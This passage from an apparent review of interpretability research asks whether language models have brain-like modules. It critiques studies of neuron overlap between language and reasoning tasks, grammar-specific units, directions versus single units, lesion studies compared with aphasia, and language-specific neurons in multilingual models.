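The objection is much harder to dismiss for language. Five of the eight tasks test agreement, and three of those test agreement between a noun and a word like "this" or "these". Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that different types of agreement recruit the same units, so these five tasks should overlap. They form ten of the 28 pairs of language tasks. If those ten pairs accounted for the entire result, their average overlap would be 28% and their average drop in accuracy 57 points, which are both high but possible.

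The averages could therefore reflect a set of neurons for agreement rather than for language as a whole. Comparisons between tasks as different as agreement and hypernymy (knowing that sapphires are gems) are more informative. In the brain, grammar and word meaning engage the same regions. If disabling agreement neurons also damaged hypernymy, that would be much better evidence of a general language system than damage to another kind of agreement.

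### Tasks never tested in brains

Han and colleagues assigned each task to a brain network from general knowledge of what that network does. They acknowledge that researchers have not measured brain responses to many of the tasks, so the assignments are hypotheses. Some are well supported. For example, brain imaging has shown that arithmetic and reading computer code both engage the multiple demand network.

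Logic is a more doubtful case. Kean and colleagues found that harder syllogisms engaged frontal and parietal areas outside the multiple demand network, yet Han and colleagues put syllogisms in the same domain as arithmetic. If the brain does handle logic and arithmetic in different places, the models differ from it in sharing neurons between the two.

This problem affects only the comparison with brains, because the separation inside the models doesn't depend on where in the brain people process the same tasks. Researchers could test the comparison directly by scanning people as they do these 46 tasks and checking whether tasks that share neurons in the models also share brain regions.

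### Why the verdict differs from Hanna and colleagues'

Hanna and colleagues found no distinct grammar region in their models. Han and colleagues object that the functional category combines several kinds of reasoning. This could explain why reasoning circuits had little in common with each other, but not why grammar circuits overlapped with each other barely more than they did with reasoning circuits, which was the main evidence against a grammar region.

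The figures for grammar conflict less than the conclusions suggest. Hanna and colleagues found a median overlap of 0.15 between grammar circuits, while Han and colleagues later found an average of 0.10 between language tasks. The studies differ more on the overlap between language and reasoning, which was 0.11 in the earlier study and 0.01 in the later one. So the later study found much less overlap between language and reasoning, but no more overlap among language tasks.

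The number of parts selected could account for much of the difference between the two studies. Hanna and colleagues kept as many connections as they needed to reproduce 85% of the model's performance, while Han and colleagues kept a fixed, very small share of neurons. When Han and colleagues widened their selection to 5%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, almost the same as Hanna and colleagues' 0.15 and 0.11. The match may be partly a coincidence, because one study counts connections and the other neurons, and the 14.1% mostly reflects formal reasoning. But it shows that the same models can look modular or not depending on how many parts researchers select.

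The type of component probably matters too. Li and Subramani's results suggest that tasks that share a whole MLP may still use different neurons inside it, and only the later study counted those neurons. Hanna and colleagues repeated their analysis with smaller units, but those were not MLP neurons, and the circuits covered a much larger share of the model.

Model size is a less likely explanation, at least above 24 billion parameters. The ratio of overlap within domains to overlap across them showed no upward trend. It was 3.5 in the 24-billion-parameter model, 5.9 in a 32-billion one, 3.5 in a 70-billion one, and 4.3 in the largest. However, the study included no capable model of the size Hanna and colleagues used, so a change between eight and 24 billion parameters remains possible.

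Other differences between the two studies seem to be untested. Hanna and colleagues selected connections by the absolute size of their effect, including those that push towards the wrong answer, while Han and colleagues kept only neurons that favour the right one. If many tasks share the parts that push towards the wrong answer, leaving them out would make the tasks look more separate. The earlier study also used base models and followed connections over the whole input, whereas the later one used instruction-tuned models and looked only at the last token. Running both selection rules on the same tasks in one eight-billion-parameter model would settle more than another large study with a third method.

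The two studies agree more closely on what the selected parts can do. Cross-task faithfulness tests whether the parts are enough for a task, and ablation tests whether the model needs them. Both tests show some separation between grammar and reasoning.

### Searching for modules without choosing the tasks

In all these studies, researchers decided in advance which tasks belong together. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, tried to avoid this. They recorded MLP neurons in three Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to seven billion parameters while the models processed varied instructions. An algorithm then sorted the neurons and the texts into matching groups, using a score that favored groups of similar size in which the neurons were especially active on their own group's texts. It moved one neuron or text at a time to whichever group most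 improved the score, and stopped when no move helped.

They ran the search with five to 20 groups. In the three-billion-parameter model, groups for programming, mathematics and writing appeared at every setting they examined. The single programming group found with ten groups split into more specialized ones when they allowed 20. Programming, mathematics and science also lay close together, which fits the finding that formal reasoning tasks share neurons.

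The separation between these groups is partly built in. The algorithm assigns every neuron to exactly one group, so their overlap is zero even if a neuron is almost as active on mathematics as on writing. Yu and colleagues showed that average activity in the groups predicts what kind of task a text contains, with about 82% accuracy for 15 groups in the largest model, but the simplest standard clustering method reached 79%. They did not disable any group to see what the model could no longer do.

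This search is also unlikely to find anything like a language network, because the researchers rescaled each neuron's activity relative to its own average over all the texts. A neuron that is equally active on every English sentence therefore does not clearly belong to any group. The linguistics and translation groups they found correspond to texts about language or between languages, not to the grammar that all the texts require.

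*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* also searched for groups, linking parts of models to the cognitive skills that different datasets require. It too found distinct clusters, but without the highly localized specialization of some biological brains. The researchers compare the pattern to the more distributed organization of bird and small mammal brains.

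## Whether grammar and meaning separate inside the model

The brain's language network handles grammar and word meaning in the same regions, so a model could contain a close counterpart of that network without separating the two. Whether models separate them still matters for interpreting language-selective units, which might form one system or many small ones for separate rules. Kryvosheieva and colleagues looked for the units behind individual grammatical rules and found that most rules share few units. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue against looking for separation in individual units, because functions can occupy separate directions in a network's activity while sharing every neuron. Their evidence is strong for small recurrent networks but much weaker for language models.

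### Units for 67 grammatical phenomena

Kryvosheieva and colleagues used the same kind of unit and the same t-test as the language localizer, but compared grammatical with ungrammatical sentences. For each of BLiMP's 67 phenomena, they kept the top 1% of units in each of seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters.

The researchers also ran a stricter version of the check described earlier, splitting the sentence pairs into five parts instead of two. Depending on the phenomenon, between 21% and 84% of the units appeared in all five selections, whereas random selections would have almost none in common.

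The overlap between two phenomena is the percentage of units in one set that also belong to the other. Two random sets would share 1%. This measure gives higher numbers than the Jaccard index; for example, an overlap of 40% corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.25. The table shows average overlaps for eight of BLiMP's 12 categories.

| Category | Overlap within the category | Overlap with other categories |
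|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun agreement ("these books") | 68.9% | 10.1% |
| Subject–verb agreement ("the keys are") | 40.3% | 9.5% |
| Anaphor agreement ("the girl saw herself") | 23.1% | 7.8% |
| Filler–gap ("I know who the man liked") | 13.2% | 5.2% |
| Argument structure (which verbs take objects) | 12.6% | 7.3% |
| Binding (what "himself" can refer to) | 6.5% | 5.2% |
| Irregular forms ("broken", not "broke") | 4.3% | 5.7% |
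| Quantifiers ("more than", "at least") | 2.1% | 3.0% |

The figure for determiner–noun agreement is high partly because its eight phenomena are nearly identical, differing for instance in whether an adjective comes before the noun. The overlap of 15% to 23% between different kinds of agreement is more informative, compared with 6% to 8% between agreement and everything else.

No unit in any model belonged to the sets for all 67 phenomena, although one unit in Gemma belonged to 52. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that the models have no general-purpose grammar units. The low overlaps are also evidence against the simpler explanation that the units only respond to unexpected words, because then most phenomena should share the same units.

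The evidence that agreement units respond to grammar rather than meaning is weaker. As a control, the researchers swapped a noun or verb for another of similar length and frequency, which changes the meaning but keeps the sentence grammatical. Units that responded to these swaps had a 13.3% overlap with the agreement units, a little lower than the overlap between kinds of agreement. This is about twice the overlap between agreement and other grammar, so by this measure agreement is closer to word choice than to the rest of grammar.

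Results from other languages are mixed too. In Russian, different kinds of agreement shared 22% to 26% of their units, while agreement and other phenomena shared 16% to 19%. In Chinese, different kinds of agreement shared only 0.5% to 2.5%, hardly different from chance. Agreement in Chinese is also rather different, since it includes matching a noun with the right counting word.

### Removing more units

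Kryvosheieva and colleagues zeroed each phenomenon's units and tested the model on new sentence pairs for the same phenomenon. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Units set to zero | Selected units | Random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |

When 0.5% of units are ablated, ablating the selected units does over five times as much damage as ablating random ones. At 5%, it does only about a fifth more, so the ablation is informative only when it is small.

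Disabling five times as many random units does more than seven times the damage. A few critical units could explain this. If a model had 50 units it could not work without, a random 1% of all units would include at least one of them about 39% of the time, and a random 5% about 92% of the time. The gap between selected and random units could therefore shrink because disabling a random 5% usually breaks something that every phenomenon needs, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the selected units are unimportant.

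The averages also depend heavily on two models. At 1%, accuracy fell by 20.9 points in Gemma and 12.7 in Mistral, but by an average of 3.9 in the other five. Removing units did not reliably lower accuracy more for phenomena with more stable sets of units (r = 0.16). As with the theory of mind units, how consistently a unit responds poorly predicts whether the model depends on it.

These experiments also do not causally test the main finding about agreement. The researchers removed the units for each phenomenon, but did not check whether removing the units for one kind of agreement makes the model worse at another.

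### Directions that share every neuron

All these results depend on treating single units as the natural parts of a model. Suppose the activity of a two-neuron network depends on whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural and whether the sentence is about animals or tools.

| Subject | Topic | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | Neuron 2 minus neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | Animals | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
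| Plural | Tools | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Singular | Animals | −2 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Singular | Tools | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Neither neuron specializes in grammatical number or topic. Zeroing neuron 1 erases both in the two middle rows and changes nothing in the others. But the sum of the two neurons' activations depends only on number, and the difference depends only on topic. On a graph with one neuron on each axis, the sum and difference are diagonal directions at right angles, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees lines up one axis with number and the other with topic.

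We can then remove number alone by subtracting half the sum from each neuron's value. In the second row, (2, 0) becomes (1, −1). The sum is now 0, but the difference is still −2, so only the topic information remains.

This is a particular concern for coordinates of block outputs, the units that Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) explains that rotating the whole running total and adjusting the neighbouring weights to match can leave a model's behaviour unchanged. So two models that behave identically could have different "grammar units". However, in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that individual coordinates do have special significance in trained models, and they tentatively attribute this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. MLP neurons are a safer choice because the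 function f acts on each one separately, so rotating them would change what the model computes.

Filler–gap constructions may share a direction in the model's activity but not units. In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked", so the sentence can end there. If "that" replaces "who", the sentence needs an object such as "him". Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, trained a single direction in Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters so that copying activity along it from one sentence to the other would change which ending the model expects. Directions trained on some constructions also worked on constructions left out of training, and worked significantly better on these than on two control tasks, one of which had the same possible endings.

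Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that filler–gap phenomena share only 13% of their units. Both results can be right if the common signal is spread thinly over thousands of coordinates, because few coordinates would then reach the top 1% for both phenomena.

The size of a trained direction's effect can be misleading. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found in *Whose Effect Is It?* that such directions often change a model's answer more than copying its entire activity at the same place. In a small Qwen model reading film reviews, one direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input did. They traced most of the excess to the training objective, which keeps rewarding larger effects. Boguraev and colleagues used an objective of this kind, so the effects of their directions may overstate how much the models normally rely on them. But exaggeration alone wouldn't explain why the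 directions transfer so much better to other filler–gap constructions than to the controls.

### Three levels of separation

Saha and colleagues distinguish three levels at which two functions might separate. At each level they train a table of weights, Q, that converts a network's activity h into new coordinates and divides these into three parts:

Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_rest)

Here z_A should serve function A, z_B should serve function B, and z_rest holds whatever is left. The levels differ in what Q may do:

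- At the unit level, Q can only reorder the neurons, so each function must have its own.
- At the orthogonal level, Q can rotate the axes, as in the two-neuron example.
- At the linear level, Q can also stretch and skew the space, within a limit, as long as the change is reversible. This can separate directions that are not at right angles.

To test a separation, the researchers set z_A to zero, convert the activity back to its original form and let the network continue. They then do the same with z_B. They summarize the result with a double dissociation index:

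DDI = max(0, min(s_A, s_B) − max(c_A, c_B))

The two s values are the intended drops in accuracy, on task A after removing z_A and on task B after removing z_B. The two c values are the collateral drops on the other task. The index subtracts the larger collateral drop from the smaller intended one, so a single ablation can lower it, either by having little effect on its intended task or by harming the other one.

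In one experiment, a network judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, with 87.2% accuracy on each. Removing the motion part lowered accuracy to 50.8% for motion and 83.6% for colour. Removing the colour part lowered it to 55.8% for colour and 84.6% for motion. The intended drops are therefore 0.364 and 0.314, and the collateral drops are 0.036 and 0.026, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. This is a strong result because guessing would score 50%, so the index could not go much above 0.37. The index reached 0.28 only at the linear level and was close to zero at the unit and orthogonal levels.

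### Recurrent networks

The main test used recurrent networks, which update the same set of neurons at each time step. Each network had 256 neurons and had learned 11 simple tasks. Saha and colleagues compared two tasks with nothing obvious in common, pointing away from a stimulus and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used softplus, a function that keeps a neuron's activity above zero, and others used tanh, which keeps it between −1 and 1.

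| Level | DDI, softplus networks | DDI, tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, disabling the neurons that seemed most specialized for one task harmed the other task just as much. A trained search for a better division of the neurons reached only 0.08. Removing directions instead of neurons, however, clearly separated the two tasks. Researchers who tested only neurons would have wrongly concluded that nothing in these networks was separate.

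Some of the improvement from level to level comes from the procedure, because each flexible search starts from the result of a stricter one, and the researchers keep the version that scores best on an approximate measure of selective damage. The index still stayed at about 0.05 or below, even with the most favourable settings, when one task included the other or both relied on the same comparison.

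### Grammar and meaning in language models

For language models, Saha and colleagues trained Q on activity from the second-to-last layer, averaged over all the tokens of a sentence. They used 3,900 sentences, each paired with a paraphrase and with another sentence that has the same structure but a different meaning. The training rewards one part of the activity for being similar between paraphrases and another part for being similar between sentences with the same structure.

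They then tested whether each part could retrieve the right match for 627 new sentences. In the grammar test, the match was one sentence with the same structure among 70 paraphrases. In the meaning test, it was one paraphrase among 70 sentences with the same structure. The selectivity score is (own − other) / own, where "own" is the success rate of the part trained for that property and "other" is the success rate of the other part. The table gives the grammar score, then the meaning score, counting only the closest match.

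| Model | Unit | Orthogonal | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 0.17 / 0.04 | 0.95 / 0.56 | 0.98 / 0.80 |
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 0.33 / 0.16 | 0.85 / 0.67 | 0.94 / 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.85 / 0.48 | 0.95 / 0.79 |

Directions again separate much better than units do. But the scores are ratios, so they don't show how often retrieval succeeded. Success rates of 80% and 5% give a score of 0.94, and so do rates of 16% and 1%.

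A larger problem is that the paper's abstract describes grammar and meaning as separating under ablation, but the ablation test covered only the recurrent networks, not the language models. Retrieval shows that certain directions carry information about grammar, but it doesn't show that the model uses them to produce grammatical sentences.

In the motion and colour experiment, a single direction predicted the strength of the motion well (R² = 0.77), but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

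The retrieval tests may also depend on shared words rather than on grammar and meaning. Two sentences with matching structures, "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing" and "Dolphins navigate through echoes in their brains when hunting", share "through", "their" and "when". Paraphrases tend to share content words such as "library" and "books". One part of the model's activity could therefore do well on the structure test by tracking small grammatical words, and another could do well on the paraphrase test by tracking content words. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrases share words. They report that sentences with matching structures share few tokens at the same position, but position matters little once the activity is averaged over the sentence.

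### Whether the transformation creates the separation

A flexible enough map can find almost any structure. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, unrestricted maps can always match a network's activity perfectly to a chosen algorithm. In experiments, non-linear maps succeeded over 80% of the time even in models with random weights. Linear maps do not have this problem in the same form, which is a good reason for Saha and colleagues to use them.

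A linear map can't add information about grammar that the activity lacks, but it can stretch a faint signal until it dominates the distances between sentences. A high retrieval score therefore doesn't show that the signal was originally prominent. Stretching can't explain the whole result, since rotations alone gave grammar scores of 0.85 or more. Testing on new sentences from a different source also makes it unlikely that Q had merely memorized its training pairs.

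The best controls are again in other kinds of network. In the motion and colour experiment, the average index was 0.26 with the true labels but 0.01 when the researchers shuffled the labels before training. Random transformations with the same amount of stretching scored about 0.001. In an image model, shuffling the labels also removed the separation between a picture's content and its artistic style. Together these controls are strong evidence that the method does not create separations automatically. However, Saha and colleagues report no shuffled-label control for language models, and even that control would not rule out shared words as the explanation for a separation, because the true labels would still match them.

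Another precaution is to choose the parts without specifying what they should separate. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for parts that depend on each other as little as possible, rather than parts with a large effect on the output. This makes interventions less likely to activate a dormant pathway, one that has no effect when the model runs normally.

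### Separation without a trained map

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, avoided training a transformation altogether. They worked mainly with DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. To find a direction for a sentence's grammar, they averaged the model's activity over other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech. To find one for its meaning, they averaged over translations into six other languages. They then removed the sentence's component along that direction:

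x′ = x − ((x · s) / |s|²) s

Here x is the activity for the sentence and s is the average. The researchers tested what remained by using a simple classifier to identify the sequence of parts of speech and checking how often the correct paraphrase was among the three closest sentences.

| Direction removed | Parts of speech identified | Paraphrase found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
| Grammar | 10% | 90% |
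| Meaning | 85% | 66% |
| Grammar of an unrelated sentence | 81% | 85% |
| Meaning of an unrelated sentence | 85% | 83% |

Removing grammar almost eliminated the information about parts of speech without making paraphrases harder to find. Removing meaning did the reverse, though less completely. Shared words are less likely to explain the results with translations than those of the retrieval tests, because the translations share few words with the English sentences.

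The result was less symmetrical when Acevedo and colleagues compared which sentences were near neighbours. Removing meaning hardly affected the similarity of sentences with the same grammar, but removing grammar made paraphrases less similar. They suggest that removing grammar also removes information about who did what, which is part of a sentence's meaning.

Acevedo and colleagues did not remove these directions while the model was writing, so they did not test whether it would then make grammatical errors but still express the right content.

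## Damaged models compared with aphasia, and damage to single languages

Most of the experiments so far scored damaged models on questions with right and wrong answers. Two studies from 2026 instead described what damaged models write, using clinicians' categories for aphasia. If damage to different parts of a model caused different kinds of aphasia, those parts would probably do different jobs. In one study, the damaged models hardly resembled patients. In the other, researchers could make a model's answer resemble a chosen type of aphasia, but the resemblance almost never carried over to new prompts. Neither study tested whether the damaged models could still reason.

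Other researchers have damaged the parts of a model that matter most for a single language, such as Chinese. Their results can depend heavily on how they choose those parts.

### Scoring damaged models for symptoms of aphasia

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, damaged five models of about one billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. They zeroed weights instead of units, choosing one weight matrix in one layer at a time and zeroing 25%, 50%, 75% or all of it. Each layer has four such matrices in its attention component and three in its feed-forward component.

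Each damaged model responded to 20 prompts, which included requests to describe a happy childhood memory or repeat a sentence, and questions such as "Do you cut grass with an axe?" Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked the answers for 21 symptoms, including missing function words, invented words and drifting off topic. This produced 112,426 scored answers.

Damage to feed-forward layers caused at least one symptom in 59.4% of answers, and damage to attention in 56.8%. The mix of symptoms also differed. Roll and colleagues conclude that feed-forward damage leads to vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while attention damage does more harm to fluency and word forms. But only two of the eight largest differences were statistically reliable on their own, and one of them contradicts their conclusion. False starts, a fluency symptom, were more common after feed-forward damage.

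The overall difference between the symptoms of attention damage and feed-forward damage is reliable but very small. Given the symptoms of one lesion in an unfamiliar model, a classifier could identify the type of damage with only 55% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

The effects also depended on which layers were damaged. Missing word endings and function words were most common after damage to the very first layers, while unclear meaning was most common after damage to the first half of the model. False starts and malformed words were most common after damage about 60% of the way through the layers. Damage beyond about 70% had almost no effect.

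This order is surprising because linguists usually treat sounds and fluency as lower-level than grammar and meaning. Roll and colleagues suggest that a model's later layers act more like articulation because they are closer to its output. However, they scaled each symptom to its own peak, which hides how rare some symptoms were. A typical grammatical symptom appeared in 1.1% of answers and a typical sound-related one in 0.2%, so some peaks may depend on few answers.

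### Why the comparison with patients is weak

For comparison, the researchers scored 6,000 speech samples from AphasiaBank, an archive of recordings and transcripts. Five-sixths came from people with aphasia and the rest from healthy speakers. For each kind of symptom, the table shows how often individual symptoms appeared, on average, in people's stories and in models' connected text.

| Kind of symptom | People | Damaged models | Intact models |
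|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 18.3% | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| Grammar | 17.7% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Fluency | 15.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Sounds and word forms | 4.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Repetition loops, stock phrases, drifting off topic | 14.2% | 33.4% | 32.3% |

Symptoms also combined differently in models and people. In a smaller set of texts that experts had labelled by hand, 50 of the 306 human samples matched a classic type of aphasia, but none of the 255 model samples did.

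Roll and colleagues conclude that the symptoms of aphasia reflect the organization of the human brain and are not inherent to the structure of language. If the structure of language determined the symptoms, damage to any system that processes language should produce similar ones.

The argument is reasonable, but it requires models about as impaired as the patients. The table shows that the damaged models wrote almost the same way as the intact ones. Many of the lesions were mild or in late layers, where damage does little, and the intact models already repeated themselves and drifted off topic. Most of the comparison is therefore between people with a serious language disorder and models that the lesions barely impaired.

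People and models also produce different kinds of text. AphasiaBank transcribes speech, with its hesitations and mispronunciations, while models learn mostly from writing. A fairer test would compare patients only with damaged models that have the same number of symptoms. If the classic types of aphasia were still missing, the conclusion would be much stronger.

The study includes one example of severe damage, in a Qwen model with three billion parameters. Zeroing 75% of a single feed-forward matrix in an early layer lowered accuracy on grammar questions by 52.5 percentage points. Accuracy on questions about meaning also fell, by 30 points, so even this lesion didn't affect grammar alone.

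### Searching for damage that imitates a type of aphasia

In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers chose a type of aphasia and searched for damage that would imitate it, rather than damaging a part and looking at the result. They concentrated on Broca's aphasia, in which people speak in short, effortful phrases and often drop function words, and Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but conveys little meaning.

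They first trained a classifier on 2,584 AphasiaBank transcripts and 259 "model scrambles", their term for failures typical of machines, such as stray brackets and endless repetition. The classifier estimates how likely a text is to be healthy speech, a model scramble, or one of three classes of aphasia.

The search had three steps:

1. Disable each attention head alone, ask the model to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich, and rank the heads by how strongly the classifier detects the target type.
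2. Disable the highest-ranked heads together, adding one at a time until the classifier gives the target a probability above 50%.
3. Restore any heads that are not needed to keep it above 50%.

The researchers tried this on 11 models with up to 13 billion parameters, and it succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target. For example, disabling 101 of the 1,600 attention heads in Llama-2-13B-chat reduced its Cinderella story to "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." The model still answered yes when asked whether it knew the story.

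On the seven older models, the search succeeded in 38 of 42 cases, while the best method that did not use the classifier to find the damage succeeded in 10. This comparison is biased towards the new method, because the classifier both guided the search and scored its results. Human experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the damaged models' answers, which makes the result more credible. But some successes are doubtful, such as the answer "You have to ask for it!", a well-formed sentence that counted as Broca's aphasia. The classifier also recognized only 38% of new transcripts from people with Wernicke's aphasia.

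A much bigger problem is that the symptoms rarely carried over to other prompts. When the researchers gave the models with Broca-like or Wernicke-like damage the other task and five new writing prompts, only one of 184 answers showed the intended type of aphasia. A person with Broca's aphasia speaks haltingly whether the topic is Cinderella or sandwiches. The researchers tried a great many sets of heads and judged each set by one answer, so they probably found sets that happened to produce the intended symptoms in that answer.

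The failure on new prompts is strong evidence against the researchers' conclusion that they isolated language functions to discrete circuits. Disabling the heads clearly impaired the models, which answered a median of 4 out of 15 short comprehension and repetition questions correctly, compared with 8.5 for intact models. However, this is general damage rather than a particular type of aphasia.

The damage also seems to work differently from Broca's aphasia, which leaves comprehension relatively intact. When the researchers restored the heads only while the model read the prompt, 53 of the 54 lesions stopped producing the target type. The symptoms therefore depend on disrupting how the model processes the prompt, even when the answer looks like a problem with producing speech.

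### Entangled deficits and failed repairs

The Broca-like and Wernicke-like lesions partly overlapped. For the same model and task, they typically shared 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion, and the total overlap was about three times what would be expected by chance. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the two kinds of breakdown are entangled.

The search method could account for some of the overlap. The classifier's five probabilities add up to one, so if disabling a head makes an answer less like healthy speech, the scores for both types can rise. Many heads also tie in the ranking. In Llama-2-13B-chat, about 1,300 of the 1,600 heads made no difference to the Cinderella score when disabled alone. The search adds tied heads in order of their layer, so two searches that reach the tied heads will start adding the same ones. The third step removes many of them, but perhaps not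 all.

The researchers also tried steering, or adding a direction to an undamaged model's activity as it writes. They calculated the direction for Broca's aphasia by averaging the model's activity as it read patients' transcripts and subtracting the average for healthy speakers. Steering carried over to new prompts much better than damage did. The classifier detected the intended type of aphasia in 67 of 153 steered answers, compared with one of 139 answers from damaged versions of the same models.

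But steering may only make a model imitate the patients' style, which it could do without losing any ability. The Broca and Wernicke directions were also very similar, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.79 to 0.90 (1 means identical directions), so most of each direction reflects what the two kinds of transcript have in common.

The researchers also tried to repair damaged models by removing the matching aphasia direction from their activity. In 53 of 54 cases the answer no longer showed the target aphasia type, but 52 of those 53 answers were model scrambles, another kind of broken text. Removing a random direction eliminated the target type almost as often.

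### No test of reasoning after the damage

Some comprehension questions in both studies require a small inference, such as "If I was at the park when you arrived, did I get there first?" But a model could fail this question because it can't follow the sentence, so the question doesn't test reasoning separately from language.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* also reports results on multiple-choice questions about general facts and world history. A typical lesion lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.89, multiplying its probability by e^(−0.89), or about 0.41. The damage therefore affected more than storytelling, but these questions test knowledge and are written in English.

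Neither study tested its damaged models on a task without sentences, such as the digit lists that the two men with aphasia worked on, so neither shows whether damage that resembles aphasia leaves reasoning intact.

### A shared core and language-specific weights

*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (Cui, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines which of a model's weights are needed to predict brain activity in speakers of different languages. The study used six models from the LLaMA2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, each with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

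They trained each model further on novels in English, Chinese or French, and gave every weight θ an importance score for each language:

importance = |θ| × (sum of |gradient| over the training steps)

The "core" is the 1% of weights with the highest sum of the three scores. The weights specific to a language are the 1% whose rank for that language most exceeds the higher of their ranks for the other two.

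The brain data came from 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in their native language during fMRI. Cui and colleagues measured brain alignment, or how well a linear map from a model's activity predicts recorded brain activity for new language input. Zeroing the core lowered the average correlation between predicted and recorded activity by 60.32%. Zeroing the weights for one language had a smaller effect. In the model they show in detail, this effect was largest for native speakers of that language. Zeroing the weights for English or French also affected predictions for speakers of the other language more than for Chinese speakers.

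These results fit a shared system with some specialization for each language, but the core lesion is hard to interpret. Cui and colleagues report that it raised the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is in effect choosing between. The damaged model therefore did far worse than if it had chosen evenly among all the tokens in its vocabulary, which would give a perplexity of about 150,000.

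Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the loss of brain alignment may partly reflect this general collapse. They also zeroed random weights as a control, but a random selection will usually miss the few weights that a model can't work without, as with the random units discussed earlier. The importance score may be especially likely to pick them out. A weight's gradient is proportional to the activity it receives, so weights that read from an outlier unit will tend to score highly in every language. Those weights would be included in the core but not in the language-specific sets, which are chosen by comparing ranks between languages. This could account for some of the difference between the two kinds of lesion.

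The core may also not be specific to language. A weight that matters for English, Chinese and French may matter just as much for arithmetic or computer code, which the study did not test. The core score is a sum, so a weight can qualify by being extremely important for just one language.

### Chinese and English neurons in 17 models

Wu and colleagues looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English in 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They multiplied each MLP neuron's activity by its gradient to estimate how much the neuron affects the model's predictions. They then zeroed the highest-scoring neurons for one language and measured how much worse the model became at predicting new sentences in each language.

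Disabling the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese reliably more than English in all 17 models. In one example from Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the average surprisal per token by 10.7 nats (natural-log units) for a Chinese sentence and 0.5 for an English one. But disabling the English neurons harmed English reliably more than Chinese in only five models, so only those five showed a full double dissociation.

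Chinese might simply be more fragile in many of these models, so that most kinds of damage harm it more. In Llama-3.1-70B, even disabling the English neurons harmed Chinese more on average, though not reliably. As another test of specialization, Wu and colleagues added the extra harm to Chinese from disabling Chinese neurons to the extra harm to English from disabling English neurons. The sum was reliably positive in all 17 models.

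If fragility added the same amount to the harm to Chinese in both cases, it would cancel out of this sum. But it doesn't cancel if it multiplies the harm. Suppose that any damage harms Chinese twice as much as English, and that disabling the Chinese neurons simply does twice as much damage overall:

| Neurons disabled | Harm to Chinese | Harm to English | Extra harm to the matching language |
|---|---|---|---|
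| Chinese | 4 | 2 | +2 |
| English | 2 | 1 | −1 |

In this invented example, the sum is +1 although neither set of neurons is specialized. The five full dissociations are therefore better evidence than the 17 positive sums. The other 12 models could still have specialized English neurons, since the test used only 12 new sentences per language and could easily have missed a small effect.

### Results that change with the measure of importance

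The researchers also ranked neurons by how much more active they were for one language than the other, and repeated the test on nine of the models. Seven of the nine now showed a reliable selective effect when the Chinese neurons were disabled, and seven did when the English neurons were disabled. By these counts the asymmetry between the languages disappears, although Wu and colleagues say it flips. At least five of the nine models must now show both effects, a much higher share than the earlier five out of 17.

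Two invented neurons show how the measures can give different results. Neuron A has an activity of 3.0 on Chinese and 0.5 on English, but a gradient of only 0.01 on both languages. Neuron B has an activity of 1.0 on both, and a gradient of 0.60 on Chinese and 0.10 on English.

| Neuron | Activity, Chinese | Activity, English | Estimated effect, Chinese | Estimated effect, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
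| A | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.005 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Ranking by activity selects neuron A as a Chinese neuron, while ranking by estimated effect selects neuron B. Disabling A would probably do almost nothing. The estimated effect is usually the better guide to which neurons a model depends on, but it relies on a gradient, which can miss important neurons for the reasons explained earlier.

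One method of choosing units can be enough to show that specialized units exist. If disabling a set of neurons harms a model's Chinese but not its English on new sentences, it doesn't matter how researchers found the set. But one method isn't enough to show that such units don't exist, or that a model localizes one language better than another, because a different method might find units that the first one missed.

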